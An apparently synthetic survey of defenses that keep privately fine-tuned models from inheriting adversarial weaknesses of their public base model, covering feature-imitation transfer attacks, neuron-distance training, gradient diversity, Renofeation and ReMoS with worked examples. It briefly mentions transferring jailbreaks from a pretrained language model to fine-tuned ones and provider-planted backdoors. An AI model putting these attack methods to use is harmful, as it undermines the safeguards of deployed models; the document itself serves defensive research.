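# Defenses that make a fine-tuned model resist attacks built on its public base model

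## How attacks built on a public model reach the private models tuned from it

Many organizations that need a machine-learning model for a narrow purpose download a published one, called the base model, and train it further on their own data. They keep the result, called the fine-tuned model, private. This saves a great deal of data and computing, but attackers can also download the base model, which is similar to the fine-tuned one. They then have its weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine what the model computes. They can search for inputs that make the base model fail and send the same inputs to the fine-tuned model, which often fails on them too.

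Decoupling is any deliberate change a defender makes to try to stop attacks built on the base model from working on the fine-tuned model. Researchers have tried penalizing resemblance to the base, starting from random weights, training on attacked inputs, and using secret keys to scramble the inputs or the weights. It is often hard to tell whether such a change has made the model harder to attack in general or has only made the base less useful for designing attacks on it.

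### How a base model becomes a private one

A neural network runs its input through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called features, and the last layer turns features into an answer, such as a class label. In pretraining, the first stage, a developer trains the whole network on a large general dataset. Fine-tuning is the second stage and takes less computation. The private model's owner usually replaces the last layer, because the new task has its own classes, and continues training on the private data.

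Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, sort the options by how many layers the owner freezes, which means keeping their weights fixed while the rest train. An owner can freeze everything except the new last layer, freeze only the earlier layers, or freeze nothing, which is full fine-tuning. Which option is most accurate depends on the task. On a task of recognizing 65 people from 90 photographs each, freezing all but the last layer gave 98.55% accuracy and full fine-tuning only 75.85%. On a task of recognizing 102 kinds of flowers, which was further from what the base had learned, freezing all but the last layer gave 43.63% and full fine-tuning 95.59%. An owner therefore can't always choose full fine-tuning, which moves the model furthest from the base, without losing accuracy.

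Storing a complete fine-tuned copy of a very large model for every task takes a lot of space, so many owners use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds a correction BA to it, where B is a tall thin matrix and A a short wide one. Training adjusts only A and B. For a 768-by-768 matrix and an inner dimension of 8, they contain 12,288 numbers, compared with 589,824 in W. Adapters similarly add small trainable modules that run beside the frozen layers.

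### Adversarial examples and transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. The standard recipe uses the input gradient, which measures how much the model's error (its loss, L) would grow if each pixel changed a little. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

x′ = x + e · sign(∇ₓ L(y, f(x)))

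Here x is the original image, y its true label, f the model and e the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce the answer the attacker chose.

Computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An attacker without them can build the attack on a surrogate, a model whose weights they do have, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model. The public base is the obvious surrogate for a model tuned from it.

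There is a catch, though. The base and the fine-tuned model have different last layers and usually different classes. When Wang and colleagues ran a standard attack through the base's own labels and tried the results on four fine-tuned models, fewer than 0.3% caused an error. Their better attack ignores labels. It picks a layer K and a picture from the class the attacker wants, then alters the source image until its features at layer K come as close as possible to those of the chosen picture:

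minimize D(T_K(x′), T_K(x_t)) subject to d(x′, x) < P

T_K is the base model up to layer K, x_t is the chosen image, D measures the distance between features, d measures visible change, and P is the maximum visible change allowed. If the private model shares those first K layers and the features match perfectly, the later layers receive the same input for both images and so produce the same output, however the owner trained them.

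### Why the base's features and gradients survive

If fine-tuning freezes some layers, the attacker already has an exact copy of part of the target. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, but it starts from the base's weights and usually takes small steps on a small dataset. For a single output score, the fine-tuned network can be written as f + h, where f is the base and h is the change from tuning, so its input gradient is ∇f + ∇h. An attack that uses only the signs of ∇f still pushes a pixel in the right direction unless ∇h at that pixel has the opposite sign and a larger magnitude.

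In a deep network the small changes can compound, because the chain rule multiplies the layers' gradients together. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, work this out for models tuned from Segment Anything, a public model that outlines objects in images, and warn that the gradients of the base and tuned models can differ greatly. In their experiments, how much an attack weakened on the tuned model depended on the task. On photographs of camouflaged objects, which resemble the base's own training images, even a plain attack lost almost none of its strength. On CT scans it lost more, but still cut a LoRA-tuned medical model's Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true organ outlines, from 81.88 to 40.83. Xia and colleagues then added random noise to the base's gradients while building the attack, to imitate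 the unknown effect of tuning. That alone lowered the score to 6.34, and adding a precomputed starting perturbation lowered it to 5.22. An attacker can evidently allow for the difference between the two models' gradients without knowing exactly what it is.

Targeted attacks, which aim to make a model output a class the attacker chose, also survive fine-tuning. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such attacks on small public image encoders, which output features for another model to use. They then fine-tuned six of the encoders together with new final layers. Between 84% and 100% of the altered images, depending on the encoder, were still assigned to the chosen class. They attribute this to pretraining, which had left the weights so close to convergence that further training barely moved them. Results from Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream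 Transfer Attack*, fit this explanation. Their attack on public vision transformers produced an average error rate of 93.11% after full fine-tuning and 95.22% after LoRA, which changes the base model less.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) ran a more controlled test in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 detectors of manipulated face images, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets, and attacked every detector with examples made on every other. With the other properties held fixed, shared pretraining raised attack success by 9.39 percentage points under one attack method and 21.25 under another. These attacks were between sibling models rather than from a base model to one tuned from it. Most of the pairs had different architectures and so could not have shared weights, so the pretraining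 data itself seems to give the models something in common. This matters for any defense that discards the base's weights but keeps its features.

### The 2018 tutorial test, and a recent one

In 2018 Wang and colleagues followed the official tutorials of three machine-learning services and toolkits and attacked the resulting models. The attack succeeded 96.5% of the time on the model from Google Cloud ML's tutorial, which froze all but the last layer, and 99.4% of the time with the same freezing option in Microsoft's toolkit. The PyTorch tutorial used ResNet18, a small public image model, to build a classifier for ants and bees. The targeted attack on this classifier succeeded 88.0% of the time with frozen layers and 87.4% after full fine-tuning. The high success rate after full fine-tuning surprised Wang and colleagues, who thought the likely reason was that 25 epochs (passes through the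 training data) at a learning rate of 0.001 had hardly changed the weights.

Attacks succeeded much less often on their flower classifier, which was made by fine-tuning all 50 layers of a larger base model. The targeted attack worked only 1.1% of the time and the untargeted one 37.25%. Part of the difference arises because the other model chooses only between ants and bees, so any error is the one the attacker wanted, whereas a targeted attack on the flower model has to hit one class in 102. The fairer comparison is 87.4% for ants and bees against 37.25% for flowers. That gap is still wide, even though the flower attack was allowed to change images more visibly. Fine-tuning every layer is therefore little evidence of safety unless one also knows how much the layers changed. In the same paper, Wang and colleagues proposed changing them deliberately, by retraining the model until its internal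 activations differ from the base's.

These were small image classifiers, and the practice has since moved to much larger base models. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, attacked vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. Their main target, OpenVLA, is a fine-tuned version of the public model Prismatic-7B. A patch made using only Prismatic and covering 5% of the camera image cut OpenVLA's average success on simulated tasks from 68.75% to 33.2%. A patch of random noise cut it to 48.98%, so about 16 of the 36 points lost come from the attacker's access to the base. A patch made on PaliGemma-3B, a public model that is not OpenVLA's base, had about the same effect as noise (48.73%).

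The attack failed on another robot model, π0.5, which is built on PaliGemma. π0.5 scored 93.6% with patches made on PaliGemma and 94.6% with random noise. Pang and colleagues give two reasons. Training π0.5 changed much of PaliGemma's internal representation, and a separate module generates π0.5's movements by refining them over many steps, which may smooth out the disturbance. Because π0.5 has both features, the experiment cannot show how much protection each provides.

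Language models are vulnerable in the same way. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes an attack that optimizes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) on a pretrained model so that they still work on models fine-tuned from it.

### Who attacks, and how to measure the damage

A base-only attacker uses the public base model unchanged, without accounting for any defense. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) describes such an attacker, who uses a public encoder to craft inconspicuous perturbations that must survive fine-tuning and work on any downstream task. The defender cannot influence pretraining but has full control of everything after it.

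A defense-aware attacker knows the defense method but not the defender's private data, final weights or secret key (a random value that selects one transformation from a known family). This attacker can apply the same method to their own copy of the base model and build attacks on that copy, using it as a surrogate for the target. An evaluation that leaves out this attacker is not adaptive and may measure only how well the defense works against attackers who don't know about it. A white-box attacker has the target's weights, so they don't need a surrogate.

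The base-only attacker must know which base the owner started from. Keeping the base secret helps a little, but Wang and colleagues found a way to identify it when all but the last layer is frozen. For each candidate base, they made an image that drives the features entering the last layer to zero. If the candidate is right, the private model's output for that image contains only the last layer's constant terms, which are nearly equal across classes. On a scale of inequality from 0 to 1, the outputs scored below 0.06 for the right base and above 0.44 for the wrong ones.

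Studies of these attacks often use three measures. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with. Robust accuracy is accuracy on attacked inputs, and is meaningful only when the attack is specified. The transfer success rate is the share of all attack inputs that succeed on both the surrogate and the target. If an attacker makes 1,000 inputs, of which 900 fool the surrogate and 600 fool both models, the rate is 60%. Counting only the 900 inputs that fooled the surrogate would give 67%.

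Published figures can't be ranked against each other because the papers measure different things. Mamede and colleagues count only images that the target classified correctly before the attack. Zheng and colleagues count every error on the test set, so a model that misclassifies 10% of clean images has an "attack success" of 10% before any attack. The rate that Lei and colleagues use includes images that already belonged to the class the attacker was aiming for, about a tenth of the total on their ten-class datasets. Xia and colleagues report overlap between outlines, and Pang and colleagues report how often a robot completes its task. The attacks also vary, from faint changes spread over the whole image to a visible patch.

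### A worked example with four weights

A toy linear classifier makes it easier to see what a decoupling defense can and cannot do. The classifier multiplies each coordinate of its input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Say a positive score is right and a negative score is wrong. The base has weights (2, 2, 1, 1), so its score on the input (1, 1, 0, 0) is 4. The attacker lowers the score by moving each coordinate a distance e against the sign of the base's weight. All four weights are positive, so the attacked input is (1 − e, 1 − e, −e, −e).

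Now take three models that an owner might derive from this base. Each gives the clean input a score of 3.

| Model | Weights | Score under the base's attack | Wrong once e exceeds | Score under an attack on its own weights | Wrong once e exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuned | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 3 − 5e | 0.6 | 3 − 5e | 0.6 |
| Decoupled | (2, 1, −1, −2) | 3 | never | 3 − 6e | 0.5 |
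| Robust | (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0) | 3 − 3e | 1 | 3 − 3e | 1 |

The ordinary model keeps all the base's signs, so the attack prepared on the base is the same one an attacker would compute from the model's own weights. In the decoupled model, the last two signs are flipped, so the base's attack raises the score through those coordinates by as much as it lowers it through the first two, and the score does not change. This defense fully stops the base-only attacker, but a white-box attacker can beat the decoupled model with a smaller e than it needs to beat the ordinary one. A defense-aware attacker who knows that some signs have flipped, but not which, has only 16 patterns to try.

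The robust model is protected differently, by the smaller sum of its weights' absolute values. An attack of size e can lower the score by at most e times that sum, which is 5 for the ordinary model, 6 for the decoupled one and 3 for the robust one. The robust model's sum is smaller because it ignores the last two coordinates. This does no harm on this input, but it would reduce clean accuracy on a task where those coordinates carry information. A defender can therefore reduce transfer from the base model while making the tuned model less robust.

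Fine-tuning can also make real networks more robust to attacks through their own gradients but less robust to attacks built on their source model. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2020) compared fine-tuned image classifiers with classifiers trained from scratch. When each model was attacked through its own gradients with the one-step method above, the fine-tuned models held up better. On one digit-recognition task, robust accuracy was 84.96% with fine-tuning and 50.86% from scratch. When the attacks were built on the source model instead, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on another digit task fell to 17.53%, while the model trained from scratch stayed above 80%.

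The first of those findings is weaker than it looks, because the one-step attack understates what a white-box attacker can do. On the second task, at the largest perturbation, the source model's examples did more damage than the one-step attack on the fine-tuned model's own gradients. A white-box attacker can use the source model too, so the fine-tuned model's accuracy against a competent white-box attacker is at most 17.53%.

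The same caution applies to π0.5, because the main tests by Pang and colleagues include no patch made on its own weights. They show that patches made on PaliGemma transfer poorly to π0.5, but not whether π0.5 is robust. Mamede and colleagues show that a model can be much more vulnerable than transfer from one other model would indicate. Under one of their attack methods, examples from a single other detector fooled a target 7.21% of the time on average. The average rose to 91.90% when they used the most effective example for each image from any of the other 59 detectors. The second figure is an upper bound, since a real attacker would need feedback from the target to know which example to send.

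## Training the fine-tuned model to have different internal activations

Wang and colleagues tried to stop their own attack by retraining their models with a penalty for having activations similar to the base model's at one chosen layer. Targeted attacks then succeeded much less often on two tasks, but untargeted attacks remained almost as successful as before.

### Where the imitation attack works best

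The attack changes a source image so that its activations at layer K of the base model resemble those of a picture from the intended class. Wang and colleagues ran the attack for 2,000 steps on each pair of images, which took about two minutes on one graphics card. For untargeted attacks, they tried pictures from five classes and kept the closest match.

The attack's success depends heavily on which layer K the attacker imitates. Their face-recognition model had 16 layers, of which the first 15 were exact copies of the base's. Imitating layer 15 put 92.6% of the images into the intended class. The success rate was still above 88% at layer 13, but only 1.2% at layer 10 or earlier. Early layers respond to lines and edges, which an attacker can't change much without leaving visible marks.

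A traffic-sign model in the same paper had ten frozen layers and six retrained ones. The success rate of targeted attacks peaked at 43.7% at layer 10 and fell at the deeper layers, where training had made the activations differ from the base model's. This suggested that deliberately changing the activations might help defend a model.

### The distance constraint

The defense starts from a model that the owner has already fine-tuned with some layers frozen. The owner unfreezes all of them and retrains on the same private data with a new objective:

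minimize CrossEntropy(Y_true, Y_pred)

subject to Σₓ ‖ |W_S| ∘ (T_K(x) − S_K(x)) ‖₂ > D_th

Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss. T_K(x) and S_K(x) are the activations at layer K of the base and fine-tuned models, and the sum runs over the training images. |W_S| gives the total size of the outgoing weights for each neuron in layer K, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry, so a difference in a neuron that has little effect on the next layer adds little to the distance. Wang and colleagues leave these weights out for convolutional layers. D_th is the minimum total distance. In practice, the constraint becomes a penalty that applies only while the distance is below D_th. The owner can raise D_th step by step as long as accuracy stays acceptable.

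Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, wrote that greatly changing the copied layers could be the most effective protection, since ordinary retraining leaves them close to the base's. They also wrote, mistakenly, that the method requires the base's original training data. The owner needs only the base's weights and the private training set.

### What it did for faces and irises

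| | Faces, before | Faces, after | Irises, before | Irises, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.55% | 95.69% | 88.27% | 91.0% |
| Targeted attack success | 92.6% | 30.87% | 100% | 12.6% |
| Untargeted attack success | 100% | 91.45% | 100% | 94.83% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, targeted success on the undefended iris model is 95.9%, not 100%. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.)

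An attacker who wants a face-recognition system to mistake them for a particular employee needs a targeted attack. The defense stopped about two thirds of the targeted attacks that had worked without it, but it did little to stop untargeted attacks, which are enough for someone who only wants to avoid recognition.

The gap between the two is unsurprising. An imitation attack moves an image's features a long way from where they started. Because the retrained model computes different features, it no longer identifies the altered image as the intended person, but it can still identify it as any of the other 63 wrong people. Wang and colleagues also found the iris model so sensitive to noise that untargeted attacks on the undefended version succeeded nearly every time, whichever layer they aimed at. Much of the remaining 94.83% may therefore not depend on the base model, in which case decoupling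 would not remove it. A test with random noise of the same size, like the one Pang and colleagues ran on robot models, would have settled this.

The method did compare well with a simpler defense in the same paper, which deletes random pixels from the input and takes a majority vote over three tries. On faces, pixel deletion cut targeted success to about the same level (30.3%) but lowered clean accuracy to 91.4%. On irises, deleting just 2% of the pixels lowered clean accuracy to 51.93%. But distance training needs more computation than normal fine-tuning. Retraining the face model took two hours instead of several minutes.

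It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the distance constraint. The "before" models have frozen layers, while the "after" models had every layer retrained for much longer. A fair comparison would use a model with the same extra training but no constraint. The iris model's higher clean accuracy suggests that the extra training had some effect on its own. Wang and colleagues also report no tests of white-box attacks on the defended models, so their results are evidence of decoupling but not of general robustness.

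### Why a large distance guarantees nothing

A model can satisfy the constraint and remain exactly as vulnerable as before. Let h be the activations at layer K of the undefended model, which are the same as the base's because those layers are frozen. The next layer computes Wh + b. Now take any invertible matrix A and build a second model with activations Ah at layer K and weights WA⁻¹ in the next layer. For every input,

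WA⁻¹(Ah) + b = Wh + b

The second model gives the same answers as the first, so every attack that worked on the first also works on the second. If an altered image x′ exactly imitates a target image x_t in the base, then T_K(x′) = T_K(x_t), and multiplying both by A leaves them equal.

Weighting the distance by the outgoing weights does not close this loophole. Suppose two neurons output 2 and 1, and the next layer multiplies them by 1 and 3, for a score of 5. Dividing the activations by 100 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 100 gives activations of 0.02 and 0.01 and weights of 100 and 300, so the score is still 5. The weighted differences from the base are 100 × 1.98 = 198 and 300 × 0.99 = 297, for a distance of about 357. Using a factor of 10 instead would give a distance of about 32, and a large enough factor passes any threshold. This rescaling is easy in real networks because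 the usual step between layers replaces negative numbers with zero, so multiplying its inputs by a positive number multiplies its outputs by the same number. Such changes are called function-preserving transformations, and other defenders have tried to use them as secret keys.

Training evidently produced something better than this in the experiments, since targeted attacks succeeded less often on both tasks. But an owner can't conclude from the distance alone that a model is decoupled, and would have to run the attack to check.

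A more careful measure would first fit the best linear map from the base's activations to the fine-tuned model's and count only the difference that remains. It would still miss some failures. If the fine-tuned model's activations are any function of the base's, even a nonlinear one, the attack succeeds whenever x′ produces exactly the same base activations as x_t. To stop it, the fine-tuned model has to respond to differences between x′ and x_t that the base's layer K discards.

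### Can an attacker copy the defended model?

Wang and colleagues wrote that their scheme "has no clear countermeasures", because attackers can't repeat the retraining without the private training data. This is too confident. An attacker can train a useful surrogate on different data if it is similar enough.

In *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) used similar data to copy undefended models that sorted pictures into ten classes. They sent the models pictures from a related public dataset with different classes and trained surrogates on the labels the models returned. With 10,000 queries or more, surrogates built on the same base as the private model matched it more closely than those built on other bases.

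Copying a model trained with the distance constraint might be harder. The constraint sets how far the activations must move but not in which direction, so two training runs could produce quite different activations. Neither paper tested this.

Chen and colleagues tested the defense against a different threat, an attacker who wants to identify the base a private model came from. For each candidate base, they took ordinary images and paired each with a synthetic image that produced nearly the same activations in that base. They sent both images to the private model and counted how often they got the same label. They then chose the candidate with the most matches. This is the imitation attack without a limit on how much an image can visibly change.

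They had 21 models, three from each of seven bases, and made the synthetic images from the last, second-to-last or third-to-last block of layers. Without a defense, they identified the base of 21, 20 and 15 models respectively. With distance training, they identified 7, 5 and 5. Random guessing among the seven bases would get about 3 right, so the defense removed most of the attack's advantage over chance. Using earlier blocks, which an attacker might hope had changed less, did not help. The result also counts against the worry about linear maps, at least for these models, because the pairs would have matched as often as before if training had only rescaled the base's activations.

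Here too, the distance term is not the only difference between the defended and undefended models, because training updated all the defended models' layers. Average clean accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.1%, and Chen and colleagues note that the method may work like ordinary fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, ordinary fine-tuning of more layers also tended to make the base model harder to identify.

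Their version of the loss was slightly different:

CrossEntropy − λ · NeuronDistance, with λ = 10⁻⁶

The loss has no threshold, so a larger distance always lowers it. Rescaling the activations, as in the example above, could lower the loss without limit and without protecting anything. The very small λ reduces this problem in practice but doesn't remove it.

### Making gradients differ instead

One way to close this loophole is to compare the models' input gradients. Rescaling or reordering a network's neurons doesn't change its output for any input, so it doesn't change its input gradient either. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025), which studies attacks on public video models, gives another reason to compare gradients. It derives how fine-tuning misaligns the two models' gradients and so weakens attacks built on the public model.

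Most of the work on this idea concerns ensembles, groups of models that answer together. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, used the cosine similarity between two models' gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Their gradient alignment loss is

GAL = log Σ exp(cos(∇J_a, ∇J_b))

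where J_a and J_b are the losses of two members and the sum covers every pair. It is a smooth substitute for the largest similarity between any two members. They added 0.5 × GAL to the average classification loss. They also had to replace the networks' usual activation function, because it produces gradients full of zeros and the training signal can't pass through them. An owner who starts from a public base can't make that change to the base.

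On a ten-class image task, this training lowered the clean accuracy of an ensemble of five small networks from 88.9% to 84.0%. Under a multi-step attack built on a separate ensemble of the same design, it raised accuracy from 10.2% to 50.0%. When the attacker could make changes three times as large, accuracy rose only from 6.3% to 11.7%. A plain ensemble trained on attacks precomputed from a fixed model did better on all three measures, with 87.9% clean accuracy, 66.5% under the smaller attack and 30.5% under the larger one.

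Using this loss between a base and its fine-tuned model presents two difficulties. First, image models usually have different classes before and after fine-tuning, so the base's gradient concerns its own labels, and attacks through those labels hardly transfer anyway. Second, Kariyappa and Qureshi regard −1 as the ideal similarity between two models' gradients. That makes sense in an ensemble, where an attacker has to fool several members at once. But if a private model's gradient were exactly opposite to the public base's, an attacker who knew this could compute the base's gradient, reverse every sign and have a near-white-box attack. It would be safer for the two gradients to be at right angles.

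*DVERGE* (2020) avoids the problem with labels by working on features. It starts with a picture x and an unrelated picture x_s, and looks for an image z that stays within a small distance of x_s but produces nearly the same activations as x in one member of the ensemble:

minimize ‖f(z) − f(x)‖² subject to ‖z − x_s‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f gives the activations at the chosen layer. This is almost exactly the attack that Wang and colleagues used. The resulting image looks like x_s to a person but carries what *DVERGE* calls non-robust features of x, which are patterns that the model relies on and that small changes can alter. If a second member also gives the image the label of x, the two members share a weakness. The training loss, which *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) writes out in full, trains every other member to give the image the label of x_s. An owner could use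 the public base in place of the first member, which would amount to training on attacks made from the base.

*TRS* (2021) combines gradient diversity with smoothness, which means that a model's gradient changes slowly as the input changes. Without smoothness, two models could have very different gradients at the original image but similar ones nearby, where a multi-step attack would find them. *Guardian of the Ensembles* (2021) reduces the similarity of gradients at each layer. Recent work has kept to the same setting, in which all the components belong to the defender. *DRIFT* (2025) separates the gradients of several filters and reports that attacks made through one filter rarely work through another.

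### A base and its own fine-tuned speech model

Defenses that use gradients to reduce transfer from a base are better suited to speech recognition, because the base and the fine-tuned model both output text, so the attacker can simply raise the base's own error. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four public speech models on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Faint noise computed on the base raised the average word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the length of the correct transcript) from 16.4% to 92.6%.

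The core of their defense is to compute such noise on the frozen base during training and teach the fine-tuned model to transcribe the noisy speech correctly. For small noise of size ε, the loss on an attacked recording is approximately

L_t(x) + ε ⟨∇L_t(x), u_b(x)⟩

where L_t is the fine-tuned model's loss and u_b is the direction of the base's attack. Training therefore reduces the overlap between the fine-tuned model's gradient and that direction. It can do so by turning the gradient away, which is decoupling, or by shrinking it, which is robustness. Standard adversarial fine-tuning, which uses attacks on the model being trained, replaces the second term with ε times the size of the whole gradient, so turning it doesn't help.

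The difference shows up clearly in the word error rates for one of the models, Whisper-Medium, in Polish:

| Training | Clean | Attack from the base | Attack from a defense-aware surrogate | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 86.7% | not reported | not reported |
| On attacks against the base | 11.0% | 22.4% | 57.6% | 65.8% |
| On attacks against the model itself | 12.9% | 44.0% | not reported | 57.0% |
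| Full TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% | 57.5% |

A white-box attacker could also use the base's attack, so the ordinary model's error against a white-box attacker is at least 86.7%. Training on the base's attacks lowered the error by 64 points against those attacks and by at least 21 points against a white-box attacker. The model became somewhat more robust in general, but most of its protection against the base's attacks comes from decoupling.

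The full method gives up a little of that protection to do better against attackers who know the defense. In about half of the training steps, it builds the noise from a mixture of the base's gradient and the current model's. It also adds a penalty that pulls the fine-tuned model's activations on attacked speech toward the base's activations on the clean recording, which is nearly the reverse of the distance constraint. Removing this penalty raised the error under the attack built on the base from 24.2% to 28.4%. Using the fine-tuned model's own clean activations as the reference, instead of the base's, gave 26.6%. Staying close to the base on clean inputs is evidently compatible with resisting attacks from it, because resistance depends on how far the activations move when someone tampers with the input.

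This defense substantially increases both training time and errors on clean audio. One pass through the Polish data took 5.2 hours on a single graphics card, compared with 0.42 hours for ordinary fine-tuning and 2.91 for standard adversarial fine-tuning. Averaged over all models and languages, the word error rate on clean audio rose from 16.4% to 18.9%.

The claim that distance training has no countermeasure was based on the attacker not having the private data. Nafez and colleagues also measured how much this weakens the attack, though on a different defense from the one Wang and colleagues proposed. Their defense-aware attacker repeated the whole procedure on public audiobook recordings and used the result as a surrogate. In a second test, the attacker also had the private training data and lacked only the random seed. In Polish, the error on Whisper-Medium was 44.1% with the audiobooks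 and 48.6% with the private data. The gap was about 4.5 points in all four combinations of model and language they tried. For this defense, at least, keeping the data private did little to stop an attacker who could find other recordings in the same language.

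## Starting from random weights and copying only the base's features

An owner can also train the model from scratch, starting from random weights instead of the base's and using only the private data. An attacker working from the base then has much less to exploit, but private datasets are usually small, so the resulting models are often poor.

In *ReMoS*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) measured the accuracy lost by training from scratch, using two standard image networks, ResNet18 and ResNet50, on five tasks: recognizing indoor scenes, birds, flowers, human actions and dog breeds. They attacked each private model with images made on its public base. The ordinary fine-tuned model misclassified more than half of these images in eight of the ten combinations of network and task. Models trained from scratch misclassified the fewest, but their clean accuracy averaged only 0.58 times that of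 the fine-tuned models. At that ratio, if fine-tuning reached 80% on a task, training from scratch would reach about 46%.

### Renofeation

Chin, Zhang and Marculescu proposed Renofeation in 2020 to recover some of that accuracy. The private model starts from random weights but learns from the base as well as from the labels. In outline, training minimizes

CrossEntropy(y, S(x)) + λ Σ_K ‖S_K(x) − T_K(x)‖²

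where S is the private model and T the frozen base, with S_K and T_K as in the distance constraint. The second term is feature distillation, which rewards the private model for reproducing the base's features on the private images. Neuron-distance training does the reverse: it keeps the base's weights as a starting point and pushes the features away.

Renofeation also uses dropout and stochastic weight averaging. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, so the private model has to match the base's features with parts of its own network missing. This is the noise in "noisy feature distillation", the method's other name. Stochastic weight averaging takes the mean of the weights at several points in training, which usually makes the model less sensitive to small weight changes.

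Zhang and colleagues tested Renofeation alongside two simpler methods that help separate the effects of its parts. DELTA starts from the base's weights and adds a feature-matching term. DELTA-R also matches features but starts from random weights.

| Method | Starting weights | Training signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Base | Labels | High accuracy, high attack success |
| DELTA | Base | Labels and base's features | Sometimes more accurate than fine-tuning, attack success above 75% on ResNet18 |
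| From scratch | Random | Labels | Lowest accuracy, lowest attack success |
| DELTA-R | Random | Labels and base's features | More accurate than from scratch, less than fine-tuning |
| Renofeation | Random | Labels and base's features, with dropout and averaging | More accurate than from scratch, less than fine-tuning |

Attacks succeeded more often on models trained with DELTA than on ordinarily fine-tuned ones, so matching the base's features doesn't protect a model and probably does some harm. Zhang and colleagues did find that the random-start methods reduce inherited weaknesses, and the random start is the obvious reason.

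Distillation recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Both random-start methods did worse on ResNet50 than on the smaller ResNet18, probably because a larger network is harder to train on a small dataset. The test may be somewhat unfair to the random-start methods, because every method got 30,000 training steps and a network that starts from random weights usually needs more steps than one that starts from a good base.

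### Why the features can bring their weaknesses along

A random start can remove base weights that the training data doesn't constrain, as the toy classifier with four weights shows. The base's weights were (2, 2, 1, 1). Suppose the owner trains a new classifier to reproduce the base's scores on private inputs whose last two coordinates are always zero. The first two weights have to reach 2. The last two don't affect the score during training, so they stay at their random starting values.

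If training started from the base, those two weights are still 1 and 1, and the base's attack lowers a score of 4 to 4 − 6e. If they started at random values of 0.3 and −0.4, the same attack lowers it to 4 − 3.9e. The random start removes weaknesses that training on the private data would leave unchanged, but not the 4e from the first two weights, because the new model needs those weights to reproduce the base's scores.

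In real networks, the part that remains can be large. In *AdaptGuard*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2023) studied owners who adapt a model from an untrusted provider. They used distillation, training a student model to match the original model's output probabilities on unlabeled images, and then adapted the student instead of the original. The provider attacked with a universal perturbation, a single faint pattern that causes errors on most images. Averaged over three tasks, accuracy under this attack was 62.8% without the defense and 61.1% with distillation alone. It rose to 79.0% only when they also trained the student on adversarial examples.

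Distillation alone did much better against a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger that the provider trains into the model. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 34.0% to 59.3%. The student learns from clean images, which never contain the trigger, so it has little chance to learn the response. A universal perturbation probably exploits features that the model also uses on ordinary images, and the student has to learn those.

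However, this experiment did not test Renofeation, because the student started from public weights trained on ImageNet, a large image collection. The provider's model probably did too, so some of the weakness may have come from those shared weights.

Other experiments show more directly that students can learn a teacher's faults. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), small text models learned from a teacher trained to write "tha" for "the". They made the same mistake more often as training put more weight on matching the teacher. In *Teach Me to Trick* (2025), a student distilled from two teachers appeared almost as useful to an attacker as the teachers themselves. Attacks built on the student fooled a separate image classifier 95% of the time, compared with 96% for attacks built on both teachers together, though the changes to the images were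 large, which makes high rates easier to reach.

Some weaknesses even seem to be specific to a model and its copies. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a search for inputs that fool a source model's copies but not models trained independently. It scores each input by

Transfer(copies) × (1 − Transfer(independent models))

An input that fools 90% of the copies and 20% of the independent models scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Such inputs can help a model's owner prove that someone copied it. They also suggest that a private model a defender distills from a public base may behave like one of the copies.

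### Keeping only the weights the task uses

Zhang and colleagues' own method, relevant model slicing (ReMoS), keeps most of the base. It borrows an idea from software engineering, where a developer can reduce inherited bugs by reusing only the parts of a library that an application needs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the private training images through the base and count how often each neuron's activation exceeds a threshold. Each weight gets the sum of the counts for the two neurons it connects.
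2. Rank all the weights by this count and, separately, by absolute size. A weight's score is its rank by count minus its rank by size.
3. Keep the weights with the highest scores and set the others to zero.
4. Fine-tune the whole network on the private data as usual.

If 100 weights are ranked from lowest to highest, ReMoS would probably keep one that ranks 90th by count and 20th by size, which scores 70, and would drop one that ranks 20th by count and 95th by size, which scores −75. Large weights matter more to what the base computes, so a large weight that the private task rarely uses is likely to serve some other purpose, and an attacker may be able to exploit it. In the toy example, ReMoS would aim to set the last two weights to zero, and the attack built on the base would then lower the score to 4 − 4e.

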